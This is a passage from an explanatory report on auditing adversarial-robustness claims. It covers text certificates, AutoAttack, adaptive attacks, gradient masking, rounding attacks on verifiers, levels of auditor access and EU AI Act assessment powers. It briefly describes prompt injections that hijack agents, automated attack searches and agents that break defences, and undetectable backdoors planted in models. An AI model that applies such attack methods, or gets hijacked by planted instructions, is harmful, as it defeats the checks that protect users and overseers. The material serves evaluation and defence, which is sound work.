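Certificates for text exist, but they cover much smaller perturbation sets. Most adapt randomised smoothing by taking a vote over the model's outputs on copies of the prompt with words removed or replaced. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies predictions against word-level changes such as synonym substitution. It filters out copies whose meaning has drifted, which gives tighter bounds than earlier methods with less computation.

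Such sets are narrow. If an attacker may replace up to three words in a 20-word prompt, and each word has five synonyms, there are 147,351 allowed texts. A certificate that covers them all is a real proof and avoids tedious testing, but none of these texts contains an added sentence, so the certificate doesn't cover a planted instruction or a rewritten request. A proof for the whole embedding budget in CAT would have the same weakness, because almost no other text falls within that budget.

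The method in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) strengthens both per-example certificates and population-level guarantees, but only for random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. These guarantees don't cover attackers, who choose their changes deliberately.

The certificates in earlier sections prove that a label stays the same, but a chatbot's answer has no single correct label, and an agent's answer may be a long series of actions. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current certificates best fit single components, such as an image encoder under bounded changes, and that certifying text generation or instruction following from end to end remains challenging.

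### Which claims a developer can support

A developer can make a procedure claim about any of these methods, but the claim has to list more details than one about an image classifier. For SecPO, it would include the attacker and judge models, their instructions, the number of attempts and the source of the borrowed tasks. The attacker and judge were both commercial Gemini models, so an exact rerun depends on Google keeping the same versions available. Chen and colleagues released the injections they found, so others can at least repeat the training that reuses them.

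Attack-tested claims are the strongest that a developer can now support for a general-purpose chatbot or agent. A sound claim would be, for example, that a named search with up to 800 attempts per case succeeded in 7 of 80 AgentDojo cases. The developer should also name the judge. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 responses by hand and found that a benchmark's official rule, which looks for a particular word, had wrongly counted 67 of them as successful attacks. The sampling settings also matter. In the *MixAT* experiments, a model was more likely to give at least one harmful answer in ten tries when its answers were more random.

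Some methods can certify robustness on narrow tasks, such as classifying text in which an attacker may replace words with synonyms. No method can yet certify the guarantees users care about, that no prompt will produce a harmful answer or that no document will hijack an agent.

For the same reason, population claims about robustness to all attacks can't be supported. With enough randomly drawn test cases, Hoeffding's inequality can bound how often a particular attack would succeed on new cases from the same source. But a stronger attack may succeed more often, and without certificates for the individual cases, there is no bound on how much more often.

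## Testing the finished model

The testing routine is more settled for an image classifier with a stated perturbation budget than for a chatbot. The auditor fixes the threat model, measures clean accuracy, runs a standard set of attacks, designs further attacks specific to the defence, and checks whether any attacks failed because of misleading gradients. If the developer also offers certificates, the auditor needs to test those separately.

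### Threat model and clean accuracy

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend listing what the attacker knows, because researchers use labels such as "grey-box" in different ways. The list covers the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data and any random numbers the model uses at test time. If the weights are secret, it should also state whether the attacker can query the model, and whether the replies contain scores or only a label. The threat model shouldn't limit the attacker to a few thousand search steps, because a defence that makes each adversarial example take ten seconds to find instead of one doesn't make the model more robust.

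The auditor then measures clean accuracy on the whole system, including any step that filters or resizes the input. A result far from the developer's figure suggests that the auditor has the wrong weights or preprocessing. Some reports give an attack success rate, which Jung and Szyller define over the inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack. To compare these reports with ones that give robust accuracy, the auditor also needs clean accuracy. If clean accuracy is 80% and the attack succeeds on 25% of the correctly classified inputs, robust accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%.

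### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Developers who test their own models often choose poor settings for the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this even in papers that tried to follow published guidelines. They therefore built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD) takes 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size, starting at 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
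2. Targeted APGD uses a different loss and tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that takes the image across a decision boundary, and succeeds if that change is within the budget.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that bring the model's scores closer to an error.

The second attack needs a different loss because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 3 and two other classes scores of 2 and 0. The correct class has a probability of 0.71, and PGD can use the gradient. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no prediction, but the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero, so PGD can't change the input. Croce and Hein's loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides the gap between the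 top two scores by the gap between the first and third. Its basic form equals −(3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = −1/3 both before and after the multiplication.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one model, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

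The table compares PGD training with three other defences on CIFAR-10, at budgets of about 8/255. A network by Atzmon and colleagues produces very large scores. Pang and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss in training. In k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues, each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch many of them on or off. Each cell gives robust accuracy:

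| Network | Reported | APGD | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

An auditor using only APGD on cross-entropy would have scored Pang and colleagues' network highest of the four networks, although its robust accuracy was zero. FAB failed completely on k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack did best.

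AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test. Talluri cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs after studying the finished defence. Athalye and colleagues showed how much adaptive attacks matter in a case study of nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed white-box robustness but provided no certificates. Seven of the defences relied on depriving attackers of useful gradients, and adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

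Some of the defences contained a step without a usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans up the image. The attackers ran the real filter when computing the model's output, but computed the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. Against defences that make random choices, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. This reduced the accuracy of one such defence, which randomly resized and padded images, from 32.8% to zero. Its developers had dismissed a broader attack of this kind as computationally impossible.

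Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The adaptive attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that PGD training achieved without the encoding. The developers had trained the network against a weaker attack, so it was less robust to the stronger one.

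The two defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training. PGD training adds no filter or randomness that would hide the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues believed its gradients remained useful. Their attacks found adversarial examples, but too few to contradict the published figure. Mądry and colleagues had already checked for the usual signs of gradient masking. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, although it scales poorly to large models and doesn't transfer between threat models.

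After 2018, most developers began to include adaptive attacks in their papers, but these were often inadequate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 published defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an older defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to choose a loss whose maximum need not be an adversarial example, so that even a perfect search could fail. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. The paper recommends attacking the whole system at once where possible, identifying the one or two components that matter most, and trying gradient-free methods when gradients don't help.

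Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but AI agents have since begun to do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the published implementations, and another agent broke 21% of the published ones. These agents used models from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new algorithms for attacking language models, and these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

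While preparing the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code, but most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. They could reproduce the defences from only 46 papers. A developer who wants others to test a robustness claim should therefore release a working model along with the code.

### Signs of gradient masking

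When an attack fails, either the model is robust at that input or the search went wrong. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading the search:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Robust accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
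- A much larger budget hardly raises the attack's success rate.

In each case, an attacker with more options or more information does no better than a weaker one. With an unlimited budget, for example, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so a working attack should always succeed.

The one-input network from earlier sections shows three of the signs. PGD with steps of 0.1 gets stuck near δ = 0.5 whether the budget is 1, 10 or unlimited. But even at a budget of 1, the network is wrong for every δ below about −0.96, so 100 random samples have an 86% chance of including an adversarial example.

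Black-box attacks showed that two of the defences above were weaker than white-box attacks had suggested. Adversarial examples made for an ordinary PGD-trained network reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack had left it at 80%. Square Attack was more effective than every gradient attack on k-winners-take-all. It was also slightly more effective than APGD on the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, leaving accuracy at 88.6% rather than 90.6%, so gradients may be a little misleading there too.

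A model can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against treating the list as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Auditors should also check that each attack has converged. If it has, doubling the number of steps should hardly change the result. This check is on a 2019 checklist summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). It isn't conclusive either, since the search on the one-input network converges to the wrong point.

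Newer tools check for gradient masking before running compute-heavy attacks. Talluri's AUTO-ART does this with Wang and colleagues' convergence measure c. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients. AUTO-ART also ranks models with a score based on how well a network's internal features separate the classes. Computing the score takes about a thirtieth of the time of an attack, but the study that introduced it tested it only on convolutional networks. Talluri also describes 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that clean each input with a diffusion model. The defences' apparent robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

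### Two errors in one figure

A reported robust accuracy can be wrong because of the images tested or because of the attack. If a model classifies half of 10,000 randomly drawn test images correctly under attack, the 95% margin of sampling error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.0098,

or about one percentage point in either direction. With 1,024 images, the number that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* used for each model, the margin is about three points. Testing more images reduces this error.

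The error from a weak attack always inflates robust accuracy, because a missed adversarial example counts as a correct answer. Testing more images doesn't reduce this error, and no formula based on the attack's results can bound it. For PGD training, AutoAttack showed that the original figure was at least 3.0 points too high. For a model by Wang and Zhang, it lowered measured robust accuracy from 66.9% to 26.9%, so the original figure was at least 40 points too high. Reporting "66.9% ± 1" would have described the sampling error correctly but still misled readers about the worst case. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that such evaluations are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and to implementation details.

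An attack can make a model look worse than it is only if the auditor counts invalid successes. The auditor should therefore save each adversarial example, confirm that it stays within the budget and the valid pixel range, and run it through the deployed system again. If the model is randomised, an attack can also appear to succeed by chance. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on some input has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten tries, even if the attack has no effect. In some of their tests of randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

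Certificates can bound how much an attack-based test overestimates robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, which AutoAttack reduced to 93.96%. Even a perfect attack could lower that figure by at most another 0.64 points on those images.

### Checking the certificates

An auditor can check certificates by repeating the verification, preferably with a different program from the developer's. If there isn't time to check them all, the auditor can check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen certificates all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the full set would fail. The auditor can also run AutoAttack on the certified images.

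The auditor must also confirm that the certificates cover the deployed system, including its preprocessing. If the system divides pixel values by 0.25 before passing them to the network, a change of 8/255 to the image becomes a change of 32/255 at the network's input. If the developer set the verifier's budget to 8/255 at the network's input, the certificates cover changes of only 2/255 to the image.

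Rounding can invalidate a certificate too. Most verifiers prove properties of networks computed in exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the intermediate sum needs one more binary digit than the 32-bit format can hold.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to refute certificates from a complete verifier. They darkened each of 64 images until the verifier could only just certify it, then had the verifier find the allowed input closest to being misclassified. Tiny random changes to that input sometimes let rounding errors flip the label. They tried this on each image with five standard ways of computing the network's convolutions and found adversarial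 examples in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest and least precise method accounted for 32 of these.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified none of the darkened MNIST images, because its looser bounds left room for error. But the researchers could also fool CROWN when they chose the network's weights. Verifying a slightly larger budget than the one claimed doesn't solve the problem, since nobody knows in advance how large the error might be.

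In practice, rounding matters mainly when someone has chosen the weights to magnify its effect. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a certifier that uses a limit on how fast a network's output can change. On three normally trained networks, an attack found no false certificate for any test image at the usual budgets. Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every output of its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the additions almost exactly cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 images, but the attack refuted 24 of those certificates. When Murray altered the CIFAR-10 network in a similar way, the attack refuted 370 certificates.

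Someone can also hide a much larger failure. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built a network with a small component that detects arithmetic precision. Its accuracy was 98.1% on 64-bit and 0.1% on 32-bit systems. In another of their networks, accuracy on the same graphics card changed from 0.1% to 98.1% when the batch size rose from 1 to 10. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the dependence on precision.

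An auditor who doesn't trust the developer should therefore use a verifier that accounts for rounding in the deployed network, and test the system with the precision, hardware and batch size it will use. Murray has built such a certifier for fully connected networks. It takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. It also rejected few valid ones, except on CIFAR-10.

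### Does certified mean secure?

Even a correct certificate may offer less protection than people expect. Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, partly because wrong answers and altered inputs can have certificates too. They would show certificates only to trusted users, because attackers can use them to learn where not to search, though an attacker with the weights can compute them anyway. Certified regions are often too small to cover every imperceptible change, and they usually leave out rotated or shifted images. Cullen and colleagues worry most that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other security measures.

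The case for certificates is that even a narrow proof rules out a whole class of attacks, including those that nobody has invented yet. The defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues broke all failed against attacks that the developers had not tried or had not run well. A valid certificate rules out such failures within its perturbation set. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates improve security, but think that the way people present them makes false confidence likely.

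These objections apply mainly to what readers infer from a certificate. A certified claim about named test images avoids some of them, because the correct labels are known and the claim states the norm and budget. It still doesn't protect a deployed system from an attacker who rotates the image, so an operator who expects such attacks has to test or certify against them separately.

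## What the weights show and what only the training procedure shows

All the tests in the previous section work on the finished system. Researchers disagree about whether auditors should also inspect how the developer trained it, and developers have commercial reasons to resist. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this claim unsubstantiated and argue for access to the developer's methods and code. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard the trained model as the indispensable evidence. Both papers discuss AI audits in general, including audits for bias and harmful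 content. For robustness, whether auditors should inspect the training depends on which of the four kinds of claim they are checking.

### Levels of access

The table lists the four main levels of access that Casper and colleagues distinguish. The last column applies them to robustness.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in a robustness audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor sends | Clean accuracy, attacks without gradients, attacks prepared on another model |
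| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or activations | Better-guided searches |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model | PGD, attacks designed for the defence, verifiers |
| Outside-the-box | Information about development and deployment, such as methods, code, settings, data and internal test results | Procedure claims, and how the developer chose the model and test data |

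The same terms describe attackers, but an auditor may need more access than the expected attacker has. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits find more problems even in systems that users can only query. The AutoAttack results in the previous section support this. Pang and colleagues' network partly withstood Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores, but attacks that use gradients reduced its robust accuracy to zero.

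Researchers define "white-box access" differently, so an audit report should state what the auditor saw. Cen and Alur include the training procedure and source code in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues classify them as outside-the-box access.

Developers worry that auditors might leak their models. They could let an auditor run any computation on the model through an interface that prevents copying the weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The auditor could then run PGD or a verifier, but would have to trust that the interface used the deployed model. Developers could also have auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities.

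### Why the weights don't reveal the recipe

A very small classifier shows why an auditor can't read the training budget off the weights. It has one input x and one weight w, and its score is wx. The developer trains it on two examples, x = 1 with the label "positive" and x = −1 with the label "negative". For positive w, an attacker with a budget of ε can reduce the margin on either example to w(1 − ε). The developer uses the logistic loss and adds a penalty of λw²/2 to discourage large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

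λw = (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(w(1 − ε)))

Three different recipes all lead to w = 2:

| Training budget ε | Penalty λ | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.0596 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0638 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0672 | 2 |

An auditor who knows only that w = 2 can't tell which budget the developer used, or whether the developer used adversarial training. But all three recipes produce the same classifier, and so the same robustness. On both examples it resists every change smaller than 1, which is twice the largest training budget in the table.

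A real network may carry traces of its training. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply just above its training budget, so an auditor who plotted robust accuracy against the attack budget could have guessed the training budget. A network for which IBP certifies a third of the test images almost certainly had some training on bounds, since attack-trained networks are nearly impossible to certify. These are only clues, because a network's training budget can differ from the budget at which it is certified. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, trained one of their networks at 1.8 times the budget at which they certified it. An auditor needs the code and settings to establish the perturbation set, the budget and the kind of bound used in training.

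### What tests on the finished model can't settle

The case for inspection also rests on the limits of testing. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of whether a model f satisfies g(f) ≤ 0, where g expresses the requirement. One of their examples is a limit on the maximum loss. For robustness on a single input x, the requirement is

g(f) = max over δ in S of loss(f(x + δ), y) − 0.69

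because 0.69 is the loss at which a misclassification first becomes possible. The one-input network from earlier sections has a true worst-case loss of 0.74 at ε = 1, so g is 0.05 and the network fails. The search that got stuck at δ = 0.5 found a loss of only 0.60. An auditor relying on it would calculate −0.09 and see no violation.

The burden of proof depends on what the auditor presumes at the start. If the auditor presumes that the model complies, one adversarial example overturns the presumption, but failed attacks don't confirm it. Cen and Alur point out that a statistical test can reject its starting hypothesis but can't confirm it with statistical significance. They also note that presuming compliance gives developers little reason to disclose anything. Presuming non-compliance moves the burden of proof to the developer, who can meet it for worst-case robustness with a certificate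 but not with a list of failed attacks. For the one-input network at ε = 0.6, splitting into cases proved that the margin is at least 0.10, so the loss is at most 0.64 and g is at most −0.05.

Running more queries doesn't rule out a successful attack. If 10,000 random changes to an image all fail to fool a model, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the allowed changes would succeed, but an attacker needs only one. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that, without additional assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system. They add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

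Randomised smoothing is a partial exception. Its theorem holds for any base classifier, so an auditor who can send noisy copies of an input to the base classifier and count the predicted classes can certify the smoothed classifier at that input without seeing the weights. The certificate has the usual small probability of being wrong, and it assumes that the base classifier behaves the same way on every call, which the auditor can't confirm from the outputs.

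With white-box access, an auditor can try to prove robustness, but exact verification is NP-complete and often fails on large networks. On De Palma's attack-trained CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack found no adversarial example for most images and the verifier certified hardly any, so for most images the auditor can't tell whether the network is robust.

The training procedure can't certify the unresolved images. If the developer trained the network against PGD with a budget of 2/255, the code shows only that training lowered the loss on the inputs the search found, and that loss is a lower bound on the worst case. Even a pure IBP objective, which is an upper bound, covers only the training images, so it gives no guarantee for new ones.

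### How inspection helps an auditor choose tests

Inspection is more useful for deciding what to test. Casper and colleagues argue that methodological details can reveal shortcuts taken during development, and that the developer's internal results let auditors focus on what nobody has tested yet. They also recommend giving auditors the model's weights from before and after an attempted fix, so the auditors can measure its effect.

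The training code can help an auditor choose tests for several problems described in earlier sections. If the code shows single-step training, the auditor should check for catastrophic overfitting with multi-step PGD. If it shows TRADES with small batches, the auditor should look for the instability that Li and colleagues found. If training used only an ℓ∞ budget, attacks with an ℓ2 budget may well succeed. The preprocessing code can also show whether the developer applied the budget to rescaled inputs.

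An auditor might find all these weaknesses without the code by running enough attacks. Having the code saves time and makes them less likely to miss one, but the attacks provide the same kind of evidence either way.

### How the developer chose the model and the data

An auditor has a stronger reason to look beyond the weights when checking claims about a whole population, because the simple sampling bound is invalid if the developer tuned the model on the test images. An auditor who knows how the developer chose the model can sometimes correct for this.

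Suppose a developer trains 300 networks, tests each on the same 10,000 images and releases the best. If the developer fixed all 300 before seeing any test results, Hoeffding's inequality can cover them all at once. The margin at 95% confidence rises from √(ln 20 / 20,000), or 1.2 percentage points, to

√(ln(20 × 300) / 20,000) = 0.021,

or 2.1 points. This is a small price, but the auditor must know the number 300, which the released weights don't contain. If the developer used early test results to decide which networks to train next, even this correction isn't valid.

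Auditors can make the same mistake. Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits invalidates basic statistical guarantees. Using fresh data for every audit removes that problem, but the chance of a false conclusion still grows with the number of audits. If each of 20 independent audits has a 5% chance of a false conclusion, the chance of at least one is 64%.

If the auditor draws a new random sample after the developer hands over the final weights, there is no need to reconstruct the developer's choices, because neither training nor selection can have depended on those images. If the auditor certifies the new images, the sampling bound gives a claim about the population they were drawn from, however the developer arrived at the network. The auditor still has to decide which source to sample. If an operator wants to know about its own users' images, the source is its own traffic, and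 the developer's description of its data collection is of little use.

Bounds calculated from the training data, such as the one from Sinha and colleagues, are harder to check because they depend on the training examples and on how the developer chose the class of models.

### The case for starting with the trained model

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the "skeleton" of the model (its architecture without the weights) and the trained model. They argue that only access to the trained model lets an auditor determine how the system under review will behave. The same data or procedure can produce many different models, because the result also depends on factors such as the initial weights. An auditor who reads the procedure can run sanity checks but usually can't reach precise conclusions about the model's behaviour.

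Networks produced by the same adversarial training procedure can differ widely in robustness. In Li and colleagues' TRADES runs, changing the random seed was enough to halve robust accuracy, and Rice and colleagues found large differences between versions of a network from a single run. An auditor who read only the training code would have given the better and worse networks the same assessment.

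Sanity checks can still be very useful. Cen and Alur cite Facebook's news feed, where around 2017 one objective counted emotional reactions five times as much as likes. This amplified emotional content, and according to the company's data scientists, posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Someone reviewing the objective might have questioned that weighting earlier. In adversarial training, a reviewer could similarly notice that the search takes too few steps to cross the budget, or that a bug sets the budget to zero, but passing such a review doesn't make the network robust.

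Cen and Alur conclude that every audit should include at least black-box access. Black-box access reveals less than access to the training procedure, which they describe as arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product. It also lets auditors use one standard audit for many systems, since they needn't adapt the tests when a developer changes the architecture.

That last advantage is weak for evasion attacks, since many of the defences in the previous section failed only against attacks designed for them. Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This holds only if the auditor tests with the deployed settings, since the accuracy of Szász and colleagues' networks changed with the batch size.

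The two papers agree more than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, and that the trained model can't show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice, both of which may matter to courts. Casper and colleagues likewise value outside-the-box access, partly because having to document decisions can deter developers from taking risks. The papers disagree mainly about how much access to require routinely. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need the whole training pipeline, because large-scale audits can't be tailored to every system.

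### Certificates and developers who can't be trusted

A valid certificate makes this disagreement irrelevant for the input it covers, because the proof doesn't depend on the training history. The classifier with w = 2 has the same certificates whichever training procedure produced it.

This independence is most valuable when the auditor has reason to distrust the developer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some training methods, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient auditor who holds the weights can tell a robust model from one with an adversarial example at every input. They call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

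The theorem doesn't lead to false certificates. A certificate rules out any adversarial example within its budget, so a sound verifier can never certify a correct prediction on a model that has such an example at every input.

Efficient verification must usually fail on the robust model too. If an efficient, sound verifier could certify many of the robust model's inputs at a budget that includes the harmful changes, an auditor could tell the two models apart by counting certificates, because the verifier would certify none of the other model's inputs. That would contradict the theorem. Auditors therefore can't expect efficient verifiers to certify much at that budget for models trained with the methods the theorem covers. When a verifier does certify thousands of test images, as it does for networks trained on bounds, the auditor knows that those images have no adversarial examples within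 the certified budget, though larger changes could still fool the network.

The proof covers particular training methods, and PGD training isn't one of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open what happens with other popular algorithms. Still, an auditor who has no certificates and suspects the developer of bad faith can't safely be reassured by failed attacks, so evidence about how the model was trained becomes more important.

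### What the auditor needs for each kind of claim

The table shows, for each kind of claim, whether the weights are enough to establish it or the training procedure is needed. Population claims have two rows because the answer depends on where the evidence comes from.

| Claim | Is the training procedure necessary? | Is it sufficient? | Least access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Yes | Only with evidence that the developer ran it and that the run produced these weights | Outside-the-box |
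| Attack-tested | No, though it helps in choosing further attacks | No | Black-box for attacks that only use queries, white-box for gradient attacks |
| Certified | Irrelevant | No | White-box for bounds, black-box access to the base classifier for smoothing |
| Population, from a fresh sample | Irrelevant | No | The access needed for certificates, plus the new sample |
| Population, from the developer's own data | Yes, including how the developer chose the data and the model | No | White-box and outside-the-box |

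For example, a developer of a face recognition system might say that it trained the network with IBP at 8/255 and that the network is certified on 3,400 of 10,000 test images. An auditor can confirm the certification claim by running a verifier on the weights, but needs the code and evidence about the run to confirm the training claim. If the developer actually used SABR, the training claim is false but the certificates are still valid.

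An auditor with limited time who cares only about robustness should therefore ask for the weights first. They should ask for the training procedure first only if the claim is about training, or if a population claim depends on data the developer has already used.

### What the EU AI Act lets assessors see

The EU AI Act will require assessments of some high-risk systems, but it gives assessors access in nearly the opposite order. They check the requirement in *Article 15*, as the European Commission publishes it, that high-risk systems have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, calling for measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Researchers use "robustness" for both, and *Robustness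 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unintended outputs together.

Article 15 doesn't specify a norm, a budget or an attack, and doesn't require certificates. Developers must declare their system's accuracy and the metrics they used, but the article doesn't specify whether this includes accuracy under attack. An attack-tested claim based on a weak attack might therefore look adequate unless a standard or an assessor requires more.

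Much of what an assessor sees comes from the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, beginning with a general description that includes the versions of relevant software and firmware. The versions matter for certificates because rounding differs between systems. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also requires developers to describe the methods and steps of development, the key design choices and what the system is designed to optimise for. A developer who used adversarial training would presumably have to describe the training objective, and ideally the perturbation set and budget, although that passage doesn't name them. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

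The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out how a notified body, an organisation designated to assess systems under the Act, examines a high-risk system:

1. It examines the documentation and, where relevant and necessary, gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
2. It may require further evidence or tests from the developer. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
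3. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means and makes a reasoned request.

The notified body can also visit the premises where the developer designs and tests the system. These powers are better suited to checking claims about the training procedure than claims of certified robustness. A notified body could ask the developer to run a verifier, but to check the result independently it would need the weights, which it can get only as a last resort. It could argue that no other means is sufficient, since documentation can't prove that a certificate is valid.

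Few systems will go through this procedure in full. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, notified bodies are currently involved only for biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The German technical association VDE explains that these systems must go through the procedure when the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications aren't available. A forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, is to set out what evidence assessors need for each requirement. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the product's own legislation, but the Annex VII rules on access to data, tests and models still apply under the amended Act.

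Under Article 74, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, developers must give market surveillance authorities full access to documentation and data sets where relevant and necessary. The authorities can also obtain source code on a reasoned request, but only if the code is necessary for assessing conformity and checks based on the developer's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The provision refers to the system's source code, which may or may not include the code used to train it.

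The EU's AI Office directly supervises certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the EU amendments, it can order a company to provide access to a system, explain it, and keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance. It can also inspect premises and question staff. These powers come closest to the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues recommend.

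Another amendment may reduce the scrutiny of evasion attacks. If a product falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law, it counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Those requirements cover adversarial examples, so a developer could satisfy the AI Act on this point through an assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act.

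The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and operators of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

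## Auditing the training run

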